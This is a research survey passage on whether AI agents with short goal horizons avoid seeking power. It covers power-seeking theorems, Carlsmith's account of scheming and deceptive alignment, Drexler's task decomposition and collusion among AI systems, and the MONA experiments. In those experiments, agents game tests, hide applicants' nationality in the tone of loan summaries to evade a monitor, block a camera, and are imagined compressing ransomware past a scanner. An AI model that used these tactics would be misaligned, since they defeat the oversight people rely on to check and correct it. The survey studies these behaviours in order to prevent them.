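Power(*x*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V**(*x*, γ) − *R*(*x*)]

Here *V** is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from *x*, *R*(*x*) is the reward for being in *x*, and E is the average over reward functions. The fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Under this definition, power is the ability to do well at a wide range of goals.

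If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2 whatever the discount factor. Either lasting state in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two random rewards. The one lasting state in the left-hand room has a power of

(2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ)

This is 2/3 when γ is close to 0 and falls to 7/12 as γ approaches 1. An agent that looks one step ahead can pick the better of two states in either room. Having to move on afterwards doesn't matter to it, because it gives no weight to later states. Only a far-sighted agent has a reason to prefer the room with more lasting options.

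The best exit also depends on γ. When γ is 0, the agent goes wherever the next reward is highest, so each exit, including shutdown, is best a third of the time. When γ is 1, only where the agent ends up matters, so shutdown is best only if it beats every other place where the agent could settle. One can calculate that this happens about 24% of the time. The drop is small because this world has few places to settle. In Pac-Man, which Turner and colleagues also discuss, a player who avoids the ghosts can reach thousands of end states other than "game over", and most reward functions favour staying alive.

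Some of their theorems hold at every discount factor γ. If one action leaves open a copy of everything that another leaves open, then at least as many reward functions favour the first action as the second. The numbers can be equal, as they are at γ = 0, and the result requires an exact symmetry that few environments have. Their more widely applicable theorems, including the one about avoiding shutdown, assume γ = 1, where the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future. They conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

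The mathematical case is therefore most complete for agents with no limit on how far ahead they care, but this doesn't prove that short-sighted agents won't seek power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), suggests that greedier optimal policies may accumulate short-term power and far-sighted ones long-term power. For example, an agent with an hour left may still take over a second server if doing so takes a minute.

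Even a far-sighted agent may pass up power. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, one route can lead to three end states and the other to only two of those three. The first route gives more power (3/4 versus 2/3), but it is optimal for only a third of reward functions. If the agent's favourite is one of the two end states that both routes can reach, the first route takes longer to get there.

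Turner and colleagues assume a finite world and an agent that acts optimally in it. They caution that trained agents rarely act optimally, and that in most real tasks the agent can't observe the whole situation. Thorstad has a more basic objection to counting reward functions. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down. Most agents produced by swapping these values among the states would avoid shutdown, but the original agent will still shut itself down because it acts on its own values.

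Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can do nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, Turner and colleagues' own theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, at every discount factor. Perhaps agents would go, which would give people an easy way to neutralise them. Or perhaps a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy for this second answer, and it is surely the better one, but it implies that the number of states an action leaves open is a poor guide to what an agent will want. The payback calculation avoids this problem by assuming a goal, but for the same reason it can't be used to estimate how common such goals are.

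### Tarsney's agent without a clock

Tarsney uses a model with no discount factor. The agent moves through a finite decision tree, where it chooses at some forks and chance decides at others, and it cares only about the outcome it reaches at the end. It maximises expected utility, which is the sum of the outcomes' values weighted by their probabilities. Tarsney draws these values at random, assuming that no outcome is favoured in advance, that every way of valuing the outcomes is possible, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all of them.

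A "lottery" in this model is a set of probabilities for the outcomes, and an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney proves that if position A offers every lottery that position B offers and more, a random agent is more likely, but not certain, to choose A. If A extends the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent chooses A with probability 1. It will also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach A. Similarly, the detour in the payback calculation can be worthwhile only if *d* is small enough to keep *k* above 1.

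Real choices seldom have this form, because gaining one kind of power usually means giving up another. Tarsney's proof that no ranking by power can cover every case uses an example like this one. An agent chooses between two branches, each with the same ten possible outcomes. On the first branch, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. On the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 3/12, leaving 1/12 for each of the others. An agent that likes every outcome except one gets an expected utility of 1 from the first branch and about 0.92 from the second. An agent that likes only one outcome gets about 0.11 from the first and 0.25 from the second. We therefore can't predict which branch an agent will take without knowing how easily it is satisfied.

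Time matters in this model only because it affects what counts as an outcome. If an agent cares about nothing after Friday, two futures that differ only on Saturday are equally good to it. An observer who knows this already knows a lot about the agent's goals, whereas Tarsney's theorems assume an observer who knows nothing about them. The theorems can still be applied by ending the tree on Friday. More power is then at least as attractive as before, but only power that the agent can use by Friday counts. The theorems are therefore compatible with the idea that a short horizon protects people, but they don't establish how short it has to be. Tarsney leaves open how often a random agent would seek power if its chance of success were limited and failure would leave it much worse off.

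An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that each could have chosen any topping. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost power. Thorstad makes the related point that if agents avoid shutdown, that would help explain why people couldn't easily stop an agent that was trying to disempower them, but it doesn't show that many agents would try.

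### Long-term planning agents

Some researchers think the horizon of an agent's goal should determine whether anyone may build it. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) singles out "long-term planning agents". According to the host of the Center for AI Policy's podcast, who interviewed lead author Michael Cohen, the article defines such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time. The definition concerns what this report calls the goal horizon and doesn't mention how long the agent's tasks would take a human.

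Cohen and colleagues mainly consider an agent trained by reinforcement learning that plans far better than humans over a long period. They argue that if people tell it to maximise its reward and at some point withhold the reward, it has a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop as soon as it can. They think long-term planning agents in general have the same incentive.

In the interview, Cohen considered an agent that forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do and gathers information whenever doing so is worthwhile. Such an agent can't rule out that tampering with the source of its reward would bring more reward, and it would lose little by trying. If a takeover is also possible, Cohen expects a sufficiently advanced agent to carry one out and set its reward to the maximum. After that, its main incentive would be to make interruption less likely. The probability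 of interruption never reaches zero, and the agent can always lower it by using more energy.

The last step depends heavily on the horizon. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each day that somebody switches the agent off. Over five days the total risk is about 0.5%, so an agent that cares only about those five days has almost nothing to gain from removing the risk. Over ten years the risk is about 97%, so an agent that cares about the whole ten years has much to gain from removing it.

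Cohen and colleagues propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They don't think testing can replace a ban. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, explains that testers want to know whether a system would bypass human control without giving it a real opportunity to do so. They could try to trick it with a simulated opportunity. Cohen expects this to work for years, until an agent recognises the trick and behaves well to pass the test.

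The proposal would forbid some harmless systems. Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents could be "not only benign but magnificent", and wants the ban relaxed once researchers know how to make them. The definition may also miss some dangerous systems, because it covers only agents *designed* to serve a long-term goal, and an agent could acquire such a goal without its designers intending it. *Position* (2025) would instead base regulation on an agent's sequences of autonomous actions. These are easier to observe than goals, but a long sequence can serve a goal that ends when the work is delivered, as in the translation of the accounting program.

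Cohen has also designed an agent meant to be safe because of its short horizon. It talks to a person in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward it gets during the current episode. To leave, the person has to press a button that ends the episode before the door opens. The agent might be able to predict how its words could affect the rest of the world, but those effects would come after the episode ended, so they couldn't change the reward it maximizes.

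Ending the episode before the agent can affect anything outside is better than a simple time limit, because a faster agent can do more in ten minutes but still can't act outside before the episode ends. In the payback calculation, gaining power outside always takes longer than the time left. The drawback is that the agent can't deal with customers, suppliers or computer networks in real time, which Cohen concedes would be inconvenient for some uses. A firm that wants an agent to run its payments, for example, would have to give it outside access during the episode.

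### Whether short episodes produce short goals

Cohen's design works only if the agent doesn't care what happens after the episode ends. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether training would produce such an agent. The report is about AI systems that perform well in training in order to gain power later. They would have no reason to do this without goals that extend beyond the episode.

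Carlsmith defines an episode as the span of time over which training directly encourages a model to consider the consequences of its actions. A model could ignore all later consequences without training pushing it to change. If training lasts from January to July, an episode can't be longer than six months, because nothing that happens later can affect the training, but it may be much shorter. Developers also use the word for any convenient unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, and Carlsmith warns that training may encourage a model to consider consequences beyond that unit.

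*Scheming AIs* describes a 2020 experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which a simple agent each day either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. An agent that cares only about today should always take the point, and agents trained with a standard method called policy gradients did so. But some agents trained with another method, Q-learning, gave the points away almost 90% of the time, even though the method was set to ignore rewards on later days.

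Carlsmith's tentative explanation is that Q-learning averages the rewards that have followed each action. An agent that usually gives has usually also given the day before, so it usually receives 10 points, and Q-learning credits those points to giving. These were toy agents, and the result depended on the settings, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in large models. But it shows that training can unintentionally produce an agent that invests in the future, even when each day is a separate episode.

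Even if training puts no pressure on a model to look further ahead, the model might still do so. Carlsmith expects this mainly because goals don't come with time limits. If developers give a model five minutes for each mathematics problem, it may learn the goal of solving the problem, and still have that goal in the sixth minute. A model whose goal is to get as many gold coins as possible, ever, will perform just as well in training as one whose goal is to get as many as possible within the episode, provided it rarely has to choose between coins now and coins later. Humans are a partial precedent, since some people try to influence what happens in a trillion years, though evolution has had only a few billion years to act on the consequences of behaviour.

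A model may also measure time in clicks or words instead of calendar time. It might learn to finish a job within a hundred clicks, which could take a minute or a month depending on how quickly the user replies. Carlsmith thinks this makes goals that outlast the episode somewhat more likely, because a goal stays within the episode only if it stays within a stretch of calendar time.

The main counterargument is that long-term goals sometimes reduce a model's reward. Suppose the mathematics model spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges humanity to solve the problem within the next century. This might be the best way to get the problem solved eventually, but the model would get a low score, and training would make such behaviour less likely. Developers can deliberately look for these cases, for example by offering the model a choice between coins now and more coins after the episode,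 and train it not to wait.

Testing whether a model takes coins now or later works best before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model that wants coins in the distant future may take coins now to keep training from changing its goal, as in deceptive alignment, so passing the test is weaker evidence of a short horizon.

Carlsmith also considers whether training could produce a long-term goal because a model with such a goal would try harder to score well. Barak and Edelman's requirement that a long-term goal have some connection to the training reward would not rule this out. But training changes a model in tiny steps, each of which normally has to improve its score, and it isn't clear that a partly formed long-term goal would do so. Carlsmith considers this objection serious but not decisive, since people once found it hard to believe that eyes could evolve gradually.

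A model might also start with a jumble of habits and impulses, then reflect on them and decide that it really wants something long-term. Some people have done this through moral philosophy. Carlsmith doubts that these people are a good guide to AI, because many people never reflect in this way, and many who do still choose short-term goals. He suspects that people who worry about the far future too readily assume that any rational mind would come to share their concern.

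These arguments make it unsafe to infer a short-term goal from a short episode, but they don't show that long-term goals are the usual result. Some goals that outlast the episode are also harmless. If a model's goal is still to have its mathematics problem solved after the episode ends, it has a reason to gain power only if power would raise the chance of a solution by enough to justify the risk. That wouldn't be true for an easy problem, but more computers and more time might help a great deal with a problem nobody has solved.

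Carlsmith thinks models are more likely to have goals that extend beyond the episode if developers train them to pursue long-term results, such as making as much money as possible for a company over the next year. There is an obvious commercial demand for such models, though Carlsmith thinks research on AI security, for example, may not need them.

Long episodes would be a problem even if training always limited a model's goals to the episode. Suppose an agent learns from jobs that take it eight hours, and its goals don't extend past the eighth hour. If it can double its output by spending two hours getting computers it isn't supposed to have, with a 10% risk of getting caught, it would break even four and a half hours into the job, well before the episode ends.

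## Whether long work can be done in short, checked steps

One response to the eight-hour agent is to give it less time. Suppose a firm splits the job into sixteen half-hour parts and gives each to a fresh copy of the agent, whose reward depends only on that part. Getting the extra computers takes two hours, so no copy would have time to get them, let alone benefit from them. Between parts, a person or another system checks the work and decides what should happen next. If this approach, called decomposition, works for most long jobs, people can have the results of long projects without any worker that plans more than half an hour ahead.

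### Drexler's division of labour

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a collection of AI services, each developed for a bounded task, could come to do nearly everything people want, instead of one general agent. In one of his main examples, engineering design, one system talks to customers about what they want and another turns their wishes into technical specifications. Others propose designs, simulate them and score them against the specifications. People then compare the best designs and choose one to build. Engineers already organise their work in much the same way, and Drexler points out that a single agent would have to go through the same steps, but where people couldn't see them.

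Soares wrote that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replies that developers are unlikely to treat cancer research as one task. It consists of devising laboratory techniques, running experiments, modelling cells, allocating funding and reviewing rival proposals, and the law already requires human oversight of some steps, such as treating patients.

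The system that proposes plans could still do harm by manipulating the people who choose among them. Drexler's remedy is for developers to reward this adviser for how well a plan would turn out if the client followed it, rather than for actual results. Suppose plan A would be worth 100 to a client who followed it, but there is only a 50% chance that the client will. Plan B would be worth 60, with a 90% chance that the client will follow it. If developers reward results, plan B scores 0.9 × 60 = 54 and plan A only 50, and the adviser can raise either score by exaggerating. Under Drexler's scheme, plan A scores 100 and plan B 60, and persuasion adds nothing. Drexler warns that competition may still favour advisers that tell clients what they like to hear, because those may be the most popular.

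In a later essay, Drexler calls this arrangement an "open agency", in which several models propose plans, others criticise them, and separate agents carry out the pieces within a budget and a deadline. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he compares this to the way institutions send spacecraft to the Moon although nobody involved understands everything. He also argues that bounded tasks don't give an agent the usual reasons to gather resources, because finishing within a budget means using as little as possible. This is right when the budget comfortably covers the job, but a very hard job on a tight budget could still give an agent a reason to get more than its share, so the parts have to be short as well as bounded.

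### Approving steps and rewarding results

Even when a job is split up, what each agent learns to aim for depends on what its developers reward. Ought (2022), an organisation that was building an AI research assistant, distinguished two ways to train a system. Developers can reward whatever produces a good end result, which is called outcome supervision, or reward each step for being sensible, which is called process supervision. Engineers also relied on process for the James Webb Space Telescope. With no earlier copies to learn from, they expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

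Developers could train an AI business adviser by rewarding it according to the returns its decisions bring in, so that it learns to do whatever looks good in hindsight. Or they could train it to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a supervisor who has AI tools for examining them. They could also combine the two methods by having a supervisor narrow the options to a few that look equally good and a model trained on past results pick one.

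Ought prefers process supervision partly because the results of long tasks may take decades to appear, as with the long-term effects of a vaccine. The other reason is that a system trained on a measure of success may learn to score well by tampering with the measure.

### The MONA experiments

In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a method of this kind at Google DeepMind. They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers wouldn't want, and no single step would earn that reward on its own.

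In ordinary reinforcement learning, training pushes an agent to choose its next step so as to maximise

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where *r*₁ is the reward for that step, the later terms are rewards for later steps, and γ is the discount factor. Under MONA, training pushes it to maximise only

*r*₁ + *A*₁

where *A*₁ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the job. In effect, the discount factor is 0 and the overseer supplies the foresight. The overseer has to give this approval without seeing what the step leads to. An agent trained like this has no incentive to prepare a trick that pays off later, though it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step.

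In the first of three experiments, a language model wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned one reward for writing correct tests and another for passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer. If the problem were to recognise prime numbers, ten tests that all used primes would be correct, and a program that always answered "yes" would pass them. The model trained with MONA received the same rewards, but the reward for passing the tests didn't affect how it learned to write them. It scored lower on its own tests but did better on a separate set the researchers had kept back.

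In the second experiment, a model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone whether to grant the loan. The researchers generated the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", and an English teacher with the same figures as having "very little disposable income". When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's didn't, and was about as good as possible without knowing the nationality.

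The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera's view can push in two. Each box adds 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01, so a second box raises the score if it takes fewer than 100 extra moves. The agent that optimised one step at a time pushed in one box, as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with large errors, some horizons let it do so without blocking the camera.

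The protection depends heavily on where the approval comes from. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish each case and used the copy's score as the approval for the rewritten application. The agent soon learned to write in a tone that steered the copy towards the right answer, and nationality affected the decisions again.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied imperfect overseers in the grid world. In the original team's released data, a neural network trained in the ordinary way cheated 91.5% of the time, while one trained with MONA and perfect approval never cheated and did what its designers intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with two learned models, one predicting whether the agent would behave as intended and the other whether it would cheat. The best resulting agent also never cheated,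 but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low score to too little training, since the agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The short training may also explain why the agent never cheated, because an agent that has barely learned to push boxes has had little chance to learn to cheat.

Two of the three original experiments had only two steps each, and the third was a toy problem. They show how removing the reward for later steps can prevent a particular kind of cheating, but no experiment of this kind has yet shown that a lab could run a two-year project in short, checked steps.

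### What a one-step agent can't learn

MONA's main drawback is that it can miss good strategies that an overseer wouldn't recognise. In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made a move that experts at first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a MONA agent would be very unlikely to learn such a move, because no human overseer would have approved it in advance. In Go, missing such a move is purely a loss, since the rules define winning perfectly. In a business, a move that nobody understands may be brilliant, or may only look good because it corrupts the measure of success.

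The method also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, a model could still write a program that just listed the expected answers, as users reported Claude 3.7 Sonnet doing. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough to judge and too small to do unacceptable damage. For a strongly superhuman agent, the steps might have to be very small.

Farquhar and colleagues think developers of current systems should improve their monitoring before turning to MONA, except where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable. But they warn against using a monitor's output to train an agent in the ordinary way. Suppose an agent told to make money starts sending out ransomware. If developers penalise the agent whenever a scanner catches the malicious code, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent wouldn't learn this,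 because compressing the code wouldn't look any more useful to the overseer.

### Work in which each finding changes the next step

METR doesn't count a task as long if people can trivially split it into shorter ones, so one might conclude that decomposition works only for tasks that aren't really long.

This overlooks the difference between doing parts of a task side by side and doing them one after another. Ten people can't debug a complex system by each making a repair at the same time if every repair depends on the one before, but one agent can make a repair, a reviewer can check the result, and another agent can make the next. Ought expects systems to divide up work as they go, treating each decision about how to split a task as another short task. A laboratory could run the twenty experiments of Soares's biologist this way, choosing each one after seeing the last result.

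Splitting a job among fresh copies of an agent loses familiarity with the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee could do in two hours, not somebody who already knows the code, so a firm that passes a job through sixteen fresh copies is employing sixteen newcomers. Good notes help, and AI agents read quickly, but a hunch that two faults have the same cause may never get into the notes. The firm could instead keep one agent throughout and limit only its reward to the current step, as in MONA. That preserves familiarity, but the agent then knows the entire project, and the firm relies on training alone to keep the agent's aims short-term.

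### The time that checking takes

Checking also slows the work down, which gives an advantage to firms that do less of it. If an agent needs *t* minutes for each step and a reviewer needs *c* minutes to check it, checking every step multiplies the total time by

1 + *c*/*t*

If an agent takes one minute to do each step and a reviewer takes five to check it, a 200-step job takes 20 hours instead of 3 hours and 20 minutes, or six times as long. If agents become ten times faster and reviewers don't, the checked job takes 51 times as long as the unchecked one. The pressure to delegate longer stretches of work between checks therefore grows as agents get faster.

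Catching mistakes early also saves time. Suppose each of the 200 steps has a 1% chance of ruining the job. Without checks, about 13% of attempts succeed, so the firm needs about 25 hours of work per success. If reviewers catch nine in ten of these mistakes, about 82% of attempts succeed and the firm needs about 24 hours, so checking doesn't slow it down. With the faster agents, though, the firm needs about 21 hours per success with checks, while its rival needs about two and a half without them. These figures assume that the rival can tell when an attempt has failed and can start again, which is often possible with a program but seldom with a ten-year strategy.

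The best answer to this objection is to make checking easier. Drexler expects AI to write programs together with mathematical proofs that they work, which a computer can check, and Barak and Edelman likewise hope that short-term AI will help people prove many more systems secure. Other AI systems can review work that doesn't allow proofs, though they may miss the same errors as the AI that did the work.

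Drexler also thinks people can stay in charge of strategy without losing speed. Missile defence and high-frequency trading need decisions faster than humans can make them, but strategic plans take months or years to develop. American planners spent decades revising a nuclear strategy that allows for an almost immediate response. A leader in a hurry could pick from a list of excellent options. This is a convincing reason for leaders to keep the large decisions, but it doesn't help with the thousands of small steps between them. It also won't appeal to someone who just wants an agent to make money unsupervised.

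Competition affects training as well as daily work. Ought conceded that developers can nearly always improve a chosen measure by training a whole system on the end result, after which its parts no longer have separate jobs that people can understand. Image recognition and language processing both moved to this kind of training. A reader of Ought's essay thought developers might do better to use scarce human attention to specify the desired result than to design and improve the steps. Developers have since used reinforcement learning on whole programming tasks, which has strengthened this objection.

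But outcome supervision works only as well as people can measure outcomes. In the first MONA experiment, the model trained on the final score wrote worse programs, so a firm selling those programs would eventually have lost customers to a firm that trained its model step by step. Competition should therefore favour outcome supervision most in fields where good tests are easy to make, and least in policy and long-range planning, where the results come too late to train on.

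### A long aim spread over short-sighted parts

A system whose parts each look only half an hour ahead may still pursue an aim for years, like Carlsmith's four-part chief executive. The worry is that nobody will have chosen that aim. A reader of Drexler's essay *The Open Agency Model* compared this to harmful corporations made up of good people, and added that the aims of corporations, totalitarian regimes and even ant colonies can be very hard to change.

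Drexler has mostly addressed a different version of the problem, in which the component systems conspire. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) lists conditions that make conspiracy difficult. Developers should use many systems with different histories and opposing roles, any one of which can expose the rest. The systems should have few channels of communication, and each should face a single decision with little knowledge of the wider situation. Developers have reasons besides safety to meet most of these conditions, because varied proposals and hostile critics lead to better answers.

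The condition about different histories is the hardest to meet when a handful of general models perform most tasks. Three critics that each miss a bad plan 10% of the time will all miss it once in a thousand cases if their mistakes are independent, but once in ten if they are copies with the same blind spot. The loan experiment also shows that communication is hard to restrict. The two models could exchange only a plain summary that a monitor had read, yet one learned to use the summary's tone to influence the other, a fixed copy that hadn't agreed to anything.

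Drift can happen without a conspiracy. Suppose a reviewer approves fifty requests for more computing power over a few years, each for 10% more than the system already has and each with a good reason. The system ends up with about 117 times what it started with. Drexler would answer that people set the aims, monitor progress and revise the plan at every stage, so somebody should notice. That is a fair answer if somebody is responsible for the total, but a reviewer who judges each request only on its own merits could approve all fifty.

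### Who has to look ahead

When long work is split into short, checked steps, the foresight it needs must come from whoever approves the steps instead of the agents that carry them out. If a person approves them, long and useful work doesn't necessarily require an AI that plans far ahead. The work could even be better than human work because, as Farquhar and colleagues observe, people usually find it easier to evaluate a plan than to devise one and carry it out. But this approach would still exclude every strategy whose early steps look pointless to the people in charge, and those may be the strategies that matter for problems as hard as ageing.

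An overseer could try to recover some of them by asking better forecasters, such as a prediction market. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the loan example, traders might notice the hidden clue to the applicant's nationality and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then unknowingly approve the cheating. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the final outcome before approving a step has gone back to ordinary reinforcement learning.

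If the overseer or its adviser is an AI with long foresight, the system contains the ability that decomposition was supposed to avoid. Drexler accepts this and relies on not putting that AI in control. But somebody could still ask it how to seize power, as with Christiano's planner.

The workers may also be able to plan far ahead. Drexler stresses that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so a very capable general model could fill any of the roles. The half-hour limit would then come from the job, not the model, and a thief, or the same firm in a hurry, could remove it by giving one copy the whole project. A firm that wanted workers unable to plan far ahead could train a separate small model for each kind of step. Ought describes a question-answering system built this way, with separate models to write search queries, pick out relevant passages and summarise them. A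 firm that did this would have to pay for several limited models when one general planner might do all their jobs more cheaply.

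## How long the tasks are that AI agents now finish

Handing one agent a whole project is more tempting when the agent can finish long jobs. The most widely used measure of this ability is METR's time horizon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project's forecasters called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI, and that researchers, engineers and businesspeople have repeatedly shared the graph.

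### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It has five steps:

1. Researchers write a task, with instructions and a program that scores the result. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest amount to looking up a fact, and the longest take a person about 30 hours.
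2. Skilled professionals attempt the task against the clock, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long.
3. An agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
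5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve passes through 50%, and the 80% time horizon is where it passes through 80%.

The curve is a logistic one:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the task length. A higher *α* means a more capable agent, and a higher *β* means *p* falls faster as tasks get longer.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its 80% time horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted at the time in *tdko's Shortform*. These two values determine the curve relating task length to the chance of success. Each doubling of task length multiplied the odds of success by about 0.57, so GPT-5 should have had a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

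An AI agent with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length often succeeds consistently at some of them and fails consistently at others. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across models. When an AI system attempted the same task repeatedly, the runs were all successes or all failures in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs had been independent. An agent that fails a task will therefore often fail it again, so a firm can't rely on repeated attempts to make up for a low success rate.

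These horizons measure the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent runs or how far ahead it plans or cares. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the method to a collection of mathematical problems and uses the logistic curve as a convenient shape, not as an account of how a model's reasoning fails. An agent could reach the same horizon through better planning or fewer mistakes. If it halves its chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, the length of task it can finish with 50% probability roughly doubles, even if it plans no further ahead.

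### From minutes to a work week

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The first five rows of the table give its estimates. The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), written after Cotra joined METR.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
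|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 h 18 min to 66 hours |

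GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% in the revision although the model hadn't changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. Because the estimates for older models mostly fell, the trend became steeper. METR had originally found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Using the new tasks, it found that they doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023, and every 89 days for those released since 2024.

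In mid-January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest measured horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. In an essay in early March, she wrote that this already seemed much too conservative. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, because the model could do nearly all the tasks in METR's suite, which made the estimate's uncertainty interval very wide. She guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December, but doubted that her colleagues could make enough new tasks to measure it. METR issued its warning about horizons above 16 hours in May.

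METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to the suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that would take a person about a work week, and horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

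A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold a year. If that continued from one work week in November 2026, horizons would reach about three months of work by the end of 2027 and a full working year by the summer of 2028. They would then no longer look short compared with the planning that a takeover is supposed to need. But the calculation assumes that the trend holds, and that going from forty to a thousand hours of human work changes a task in the same way as going from two hours to forty.

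### How firm the estimates are

Human completion times are the weakest part of the measurement. Nguyen and Fithian report that experts estimated the length of 29% of METR's 228 tasks because METR couldn't get valid times from people who attempted them. The problem is worse for long tasks, which matter most for the newest models. In the January suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

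ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human completion times affect the horizons. Allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed. Accounting for them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because a task that some experts fail is harder than it appears from the successful attempts alone. If the human times were all too long or too short by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

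The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense, because halving every human time also halves every horizon and leaves the growth rate the same. An error distorts the trend only if it differs between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler describes one such error that nobody outside METR can test for. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and horizons would be growing faster than the graph shows.

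Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of the human time *t* makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced log₂ *t* in METR's formula with a flexible function of log₂ *t*, which they estimated from the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph.

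Nguyen and Fithian's version predicted results better on tasks they had held back, but it mostly changes the estimates for models from the GPT-4 period and makes little difference for the strongest ones. They don't dispute the exponential growth. When they scored each system's general ability without converting it into human time, the scores followed METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's graph may be a better guide to which model is more capable, and by how much, than to how long a job each one can do.

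They also warn that the steady relation between how long a task takes a human and how difficult it is might not continue beyond the longest tasks they studied, which take about 30 hours, less than a work week. If a 200-hour job mostly requires more of the same work as a 40-hour job, a minor improvement could take an agent from a 40-hour horizon to a 200-hour one. But if longer jobs demand something new, such as deciding whether the project is worth continuing, growth in the horizon could stall for a while.

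### What happens to work inside a company

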